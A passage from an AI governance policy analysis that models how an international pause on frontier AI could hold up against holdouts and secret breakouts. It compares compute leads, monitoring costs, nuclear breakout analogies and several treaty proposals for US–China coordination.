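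A proposal can favour the country that wrote it and still reduce a real danger. Chinese officials and researchers describe some of the same dangers, and American companies have already accepted some disadvantage. Anthropic's delay lasted at least six weeks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says his company slowed development "at a real competitive cost". These actions are evidence against the claim that no American company will really slow down, though a delay of weeks is short compared with the two-year pause in the worked case.

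### Threats and leads

The table assumes that the participants start with more compute and slightly better models, and that the holdout develops better models than theirs during the pause.

| Threat | Deployed-model lead | Compute lead | Resumption capacity | Can a brief model lead do lasting damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack through unknown flaws | Matters most: the better model may find flaws that the other side can't | Helps defenders search more code, but is weak protection if one attack is enough | Matters if the model gap lasts | Yes, through stolen files, hidden access or sabotage |
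| Cyberattack through familiar flaws | Matters little: older models are good enough | Helps stop large numbers of attacks, if organisations use it | Matters little | Attackers don't need a lead |
| Military use at scale | Matters for difficult tasks and fast software updates | Matters most for analysis and planning; factories matter more for drones | Matters in a long contest | Sometimes, if the leader can field it before the rival responds |
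| Economic use at scale | Helps, but adoption takes time | Matters most, along with power and adoption | Matters over several years | Unlikely |
| First to a decisive technology | Matters most if the technology is close | Matters most if it is further away | Decides whether participants can get back in time | Yes, if the first user can block its rival |
| Theft of weights or methods | Theft can erase it | Limits how many copies the thief can run | Survives stolen weights better than stolen methods | Yes, if the leader uses it to break in and steal them |
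| Accident in the holdout's programme | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it, but may help with recovery | Doesn't prevent it | The accident needs no lead |

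## Does keeping the ability to restart make a pause safer or less stable?

A participant that keeps its chips running, its team together and its training code tested can respond if a country outside the pause gets too close. The same preparations would help it cheat if it had promised a rival to stop, so they can make the countries in a pause afraid of each other. If the United States and China paused together and a third country did not, they would face both the risk that the third country gets too close and the risk that their own preparations to restart make them fear each other.

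### Halting or pacing against a holdout

A leader that slows down instead of stopping can keep a holdout behind it. In the simple version of Gan's model, the gap between them eventually settles at

(leader's speed − follower's own speed) / share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

The leader keeps a lasting lead if it advances faster than the follower's own research. If their speeds are equal, the gap shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. A slower leader loses its lead unless it reaches a decisive milestone first.

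The leader needs only about as much research compute as the follower to stay ahead, because the follower can't overtake it by copying. If both sides used to spend half their compute on research, a leader with nine times the follower's compute could cut its research to 5.6 percent of its total. A leader with 3.5 times as much compute as the follower would need about 14 percent.

Parrack's spending rule is close to this threshold. The United States could match China's research speed, or spend perhaps twice as much compute on research as China does, and use the rest of its compute for safety, security and deployment. The table applies both versions to a holdout that starts six months behind. As before, one unit is the progress the leader used to make in a month.

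| Compute ratio | Leader's research compute | Share of leader's total compute | Gap after 24 months | Catch-up time if the leader then stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | Same as the holdout's | 6 percent | 0.4 units | 1.2 months |
| 9 to 1 | Twice the holdout's | 11 percent | 1.6 units | 3.8 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | Same as the holdout's | 14 percent | 0.9 units | 1.6 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | Twice the holdout's | 29 percent | 3.3 units | 5.1 months |

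Matching the holdout requires little spending, but after two years, one failed training run or a few weeks' halt for security could erase the leader's lead. Spending twice as much gives the leader several months to deal with a setback. Either approach protects the lead better than a full halt, after which the same holdouts would catch up in eight to ten months.

A fixed cap on capability research could be too low for the leading lab to keep up with a rival that doesn't pause. Larsen and Dean propose a cap of 15 percent of the lab's compute. That is just above the 14 percent that a lab with a 3.5-to-one compute advantage would need if its rival used half of its own compute for capability research. But the American lab in their example had been using 64 percent, and if its Chinese rival did the same, the American lab would need about 18 percent. A cap tied to the rival's research compute would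 work better, though the American lab would have to estimate that amount from outside.

Pacing also keeps a lab's team in practice and its code up to date. Larsen and Dean propose audited disclosures, from which a government could see how much capacity each company was holding back. They think the year their cap would gain is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up a more durable agreement.

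A policy that keeps the leader ahead isn't necessarily safer. Gan also estimates the chance of a catastrophe anywhere while the follower races. The chance is 80 percent if both countries go at full speed. It falls to 29 percent if the leader halts for 12 months, does safety research and then restarts. It is 41 percent if the leader never halts but limits capability research to 5 percent of its compute and uses 25 percent for safety.

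The halt has a lower chance of catastrophe than the slow path only because Gan assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from both programmes. If each programme stays dangerous until it finishes, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent with the halt and 86 percent with the slow path. These probabilities follow from an assumed 75 percent risk for a single country at full speed, so their order is more informative than their size.

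Some pacing rules do badly in both versions. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the danger from the leader's own AI but raises global risk to 97 percent. A rule that makes researchers use older models raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the scenario, when AI is most dangerous, and this lets the follower, whose safety research is weaker, catch up. A leader that slows down for safety should therefore do much of it early.

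### Secret restarts between partners

If both countries agree to pause, each has to worry about a breakout, in which the other secretly resumes research. Gan models this as a game with four possible outcomes for each country.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The payoffs come from invented values. Each government values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at 4, and the two expect to share control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

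If both countries pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A country that breaks out gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2, if its rival doesn't respond. Each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Without monitoring, both race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from pausing.

Monitoring gives inspectors a chance to find the breakout in time for the other country to restart. If they do, both countries are back in the race and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Inspectors need about a 32 percent chance of finding it in time to make cheating worth no more than complying, which is worth about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5).

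The amount of monitoring needed depends on the response window. For a breakout by the follower, Gan defines this window as the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. If the leader can restart at once, the window is 12 months at the start of the pause. Inspectors who would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme would have a 32 percent chance of finding it within those 12 months.

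The capability gap stays fixed while both countries comply, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and reaches the frozen frontier sooner, so inspectors have less time to detect it. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and has to pay for monitoring out of that gain.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time after a breakout | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff left from cooperating |
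|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Both countries would rather race once the remaining payoff from cooperating falls below 1.0, which happens at month 18.9, when the window is about 6.9 months. Cooperation would hold through month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the agreement could not start if monitoring cost twice as much. Faster chip growth makes this preference for racing begin earlier, at month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months.

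In this model, monitoring can deter a breakout without reliably detecting one. A country that did break out would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, at a cost of about 5.2, far more than either country gains from the agreement. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) concludes from nuclear arms control that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. That advice is sensible for rivals who mainly need to discourage cheating, but less comforting if one undetected breakout could be catastrophic.

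### Why a quick open restart helps

Each month that a compliant country spends restarting leaves it one month less to respond. In Gan's example, a one-month restart delay ends cooperation at month 14.8 instead of 18.9, and a two-month delay ends it at month 10.9. Keeping the ability to restart can therefore make an agreement last longer, provided it helps a country respond openly more than it helps a country break out secretly.

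Some ways of preserving the ability to restart help cheaters less than others. A clear legal trigger for restarting, or a contract that lets a developer take chips back from customers, speeds up an open response to cheating. Neither is much use to a cheater, who can't ask a court for permission or tell thousands of customers that their service is ending without revealing the secret programme. A growing stock of chips and a collection of untested, unpublished research ideas help a cheater at least as much as they help those who comply. An agreement could protect the legal and contractual arrangements while limiting chips and unpublished research.

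A firm end date also helps. Gan's example uses a 36-month pause. If the pause lasted 24 months, as in the worked case, a breakout after about month 16 could not reach the frozen frontier before the leader restarted on schedule. Since cooperation holds until month 18.9, the dangerous period would never begin.

This works only if the leader restarts on time. If it needed two months to restart, monitoring would become too expensive at month 10.9, but the scheduled restart would not protect the leader until about month 19. During the eight months in between, the follower would have both a reason to cheat and enough time to do it.

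A threat to restart also has to be credible. With the payoffs above, a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so it races. But if racing carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's main scenario, the country would rather wait, and a cheater could rely on that. The threat becomes credible 6.1 months into the pause, once safety research has made a race more survivable. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

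Safety research thus helps make a restart usable, and it can also extend the agreement. In the original example, cooperation would last until month 25.5 if the follower had to match the leader's safety research and inspectors could check that it did.

### When the rivals are nearly equal

A follower that is better at research than Gan's standard one would leave less time to respond.

| Rivals | Response window at the start | Last month in which cooperation works |
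|---|---|---|
| Follower does its own research at 13 percent of the leader's speed | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| At 27 percent | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| At 42 percent | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute but is six months behind | 4.4 months | Never |
| Equal models and compute; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | 12.4 |

China looks like one of the stronger followers. At the 33 percent implied by a nine-to-one compute ratio, cooperation would end between month 2.5 and month 8. At the 53 percent implied by a 3.5-to-one ratio, the agreement might not be able to start. Halving the cost of monitoring would allow an agreement to start even with a follower that had as much compute as the leader.

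If both sides have equally good models, the catch-up time is zero, so Gan asks instead how big a lead would decide the contest. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is enough, no affordable monitoring deters a secret programme. If the programme needs 12 months, cooperation holds until month 12.4, and if it needs 18, until month 22.8.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan had no evidence for how much governments value survival or control and also invented the monitoring cost. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that governments don't change how many chips they buy because of the agreement. The monitoring cost includes only resources, but a government might object more to letting a rival's inspectors into its data centres than to paying them. The main example also gives the leader's breakout a fixed 12-month window. If that window shrank as compute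 grew, the date could move to month 12.4, because the follower would have less time to respond to the leader.

The shrinking of the response window doesn't depend on these choices, as long as chips keep accumulating and nothing else changes.

### Breakout and rearmament in nuclear arms control

Nuclear negotiators have used a similar quantity for Iran, called breakout time, which is the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials put it at two to three months. They wanted at least a year, long enough to detect a breakout and respond, and worked out what limits would achieve that.

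Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It also gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium. Most of the surplus centrifuges went into storage under international monitoring instead of being scrapped. Iran kept some capacity to resume, but inspectors would see if it took the machines out of storage.

The deal's limits on centrifuges were also due to loosen after eight to ten years, and President Obama said in 2015 that Iran's breakout time might shrink almost to zero by about year 13. But the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and by early 2023 an American defence official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

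Negotiators of an AI pause could also choose a response time first and then derive limits on chips from it. The calculation would be much less certain than the nuclear one, because physicists know how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much compute an AI needs to give a decisive advantage, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount. Storing surplus chips would also be more expensive than storing surplus centrifuges, which earn little. An AI chip can serve paying customers every day, so companies would press to keep it in use.

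The economist Thomas Schelling raised a more general problem in the 1960s. Countries that destroy their weapons still know how to build them, so a crisis between disarmed countries could start a race to rearm. Schelling argued that disarmament would be less stable if the first country to rebuild a few weapons could dictate terms, because every country would then want to start early. Countries would have little reason to panic if a late starter could still catch up before the head start mattered.

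In a 2009 essay on a world without nuclear weapons, Schelling imagined a dozen countries with plans to rebuild their arsenals at short notice and to attack one another's nuclear facilities first. Paused AI developers with full data centres could be in a similar position. If six months of secret progress were enough to gain a decisive advantage, each government would have to treat any suspicious use of electricity as a possible secret restart. Governments would have time to ask questions if gaining that advantage took 18 months.

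Schelling's argument is a reason to prefer slow restarts on both sides to fast ones. But slow restarts also protect anyone who stayed out of the agreement. Negotiators can accept them more easily if everyone who could reach the frontier has joined.

### What treaty proposals do with the capacity to restart

Three proposals treat the capacity to restart differently. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would monitor most of the chips and suppress the research. Kokotajlo and colleagues would make the research public and let dozens of companies catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a limit on training compute and focuses on how to end that limit.

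| Part of resumption capacity | Scher and colleagues | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | In monitored facilities; no more than 16 H100-equivalents together elsewhere | Governments count them and could destroy each other's | Limits compute per training run, not chips owned |
| Practice at training | Free for small runs; medium runs need approval; large runs banned | Only in audited clusters | Continues below the limit |
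| New ideas | Bans research that leads towards superintelligence | Public | Continue to improve models under the limit |
| Route back | Once safe methods exist, possibly after decades | Restart in 2040 in the scenario | Fixed period, then conditions set by a new organisation; early withdrawal possible |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations. It bans runs above 10^24, requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller ones unrestricted. The upper limit is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1. At half their maximum 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach it, while a data centre with 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours.

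The limit on small clusters is therefore a strong barrier, but a large data centre could break the rules in a few hours, so inspectors would have to be there already. A run 500 times larger than the limit, about the size of the largest known ones in 2025, would take the same data centre two months and be much easier to catch. Scher and colleagues want ongoing physical access at first, followed by tamper-resistant devices on the chips that can distinguish training from use.

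Verification tools also affect how much capacity to resume survives a pause. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks the tools aren't ready, so a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Developers would then lose the customer revenue that keeps chips and staff in place in the worked case. Better tools would let the data centres run again, which would preserve the capacity to resume and make the pause cheaper.

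Restricting research goes further than restricting chips, because it would reduce the number of new ideas ready for a restart and probably push researchers into other careers. That slows a breakout, but it also leaves the participants with less to use against a holdout. To deal with holdouts, Scher and colleagues aim for worldwide membership, with export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of dangerous projects. They think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that somebody else might catch up a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause. They also accept that their agreement would give up the American lead.

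Under Plan A, the proposal by Kokotajlo and colleagues, no country can use secret research to jump ahead suddenly, as long as everyone publishes. But the countries' AI models become nearly equal, and in Gan's model near equals have less time to respond to a breakout. Kokotajlo and colleagues address this with "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's AI data centres. The victim of a breakout could then destroy the cheater's chips instead of restarting its own research and trying to outrun it.

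This resembles a deterrence regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed, in which rivals sabotage any state's bid to dominate AI alone. It would give states more time to respond, because sabotage can be much quicker than research. But if both sides lost their data centres, a country outside the deal could be left with the most chips, and a false alarm would do far more damage than an unnecessary restart.

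*AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, a blog summary of the proposal, describes another safeguard, in which governments would limit how fast companies add computing capacity and robots, and would auction permits for them. Slower compute growth would slow Gan's clock, which matters for a pause meant to last five years. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan covers in detail how governments would see and destroy each other's compute but hardly covers how they would make decisions together. That could be a serious weakness in a dispute over a suspicious data centre, when officials might have only days to agree on what they had found.

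Finke distinguishes relaxing an agreement from ending it. Relaxing it means raising the limit on training compute in steps. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers who expected the agreement to end on that date could spend the last months preparing for a burst of training.

Finke suggests four months' notice for early withdrawal, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The aim is to let members leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider who has just started building. A holdout that already has a large data centre would not need those four months, so the notice period works best if outsiders are far behind.

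A four-month notice period would also be too long for responding to a breakout. If a country had to wait that long before restarting, cooperation in Gan's example would fail at about month four. An agreement would need a separate clause allowing an immediate response to a proven violation. Under the general law of treaties, a country can suspend an agreement after a serious breach, but it is expected to give three months' notice except in cases of special urgency. Negotiators of an AI agreement would want to define urgency in advance.

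### Which lead could a deal leave unequal?

Any such arrangement would need China's agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026), writing with Simon Goldstein, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle Chinese AI development, then drop the threat in exchange for mutual pacing. They had taken a softer line a year earlier in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), which called collaboration the rational American response to Chinese advances.

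Gan's model gives some support to the point about second place. If China expected 45 percent of the control over advanced AI instead of half, both under cooperation and in a race, cooperation would end at month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. At 40 percent, it would end at month 2.9. A country that gains less from an agreement will spend less on monitoring it and has more reason to break it.

The model also suggests that a threat could help if it applies only when there is no deal. If throttling would leave China with 45 percent in a race but the deal offered it half, cooperation would last until about month 18 by the same equations. Such a threat does little harm to the agreement, far less than a disadvantage written into the deal.

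China may not accept even an equal deal. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says China is much less likely to accept limits on its AI development than it was to promise in 2024 that humans would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on crisis communications and nuclear testing only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and China's leaders have not been through a similar crisis. China has also been building its own institutions. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) reports that in July China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, not including the United States, Britain or the EU.

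The deployed-model lead is probably the easiest for the United States to give up. It is only months long, and China could erase much of it by theft or copying. A deal could let Chinese developers reach the frozen frontier before both sides stopped. This would make the pause somewhat less stable, because neither country would have a lead as a cushion. But the cushion may not be worth much if the alternative is a deal that China regards as a permanent defeat. In Gan's examples, if a 12-month lead is decisive, equal rivals cooperate until month 12.4, slightly longer than a follower who expects only 45 percent of the control would.

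A compute lead would be much harder to leave alone. If both countries kept buying chips freely, the American advantage could grow throughout the pause, and so could each side's ability to break out of it. Freezing their stocks would limit the breakout risk, but China would be agreeing to a nine-to-one disadvantage. Japan accepted a smaller gap in the 1922 naval treaty, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. It demanded parity in 1934, didn't get it, and gave notice to leave.

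The ability to resume frontier research might be the best thing to equalise. The United States could keep more chips than China if the extra chips didn't let it resume sooner or faster. The two countries could set equal limits on training and research compute, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does for individual runs, and use the rest of their chips to serve customers. American companies would still earn more from AI, and China would still face more AI workers in the American economy and armed forces. But neither country would already have a large research programme running when frontier research resumed.

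The weak point is how quickly a developer can switch chips from serving customers back to research. Inspectors could require that chips for customers stay in small, separate groups without the fast connections that large training runs need. Rebuilding those connections would take time and be hard to hide. This rule would do less to prevent research that consists mostly of inference or small experiments, which make up a growing share of research. It would also slow the United States' response to a holdout, so the ability to restart would provide less insurance.
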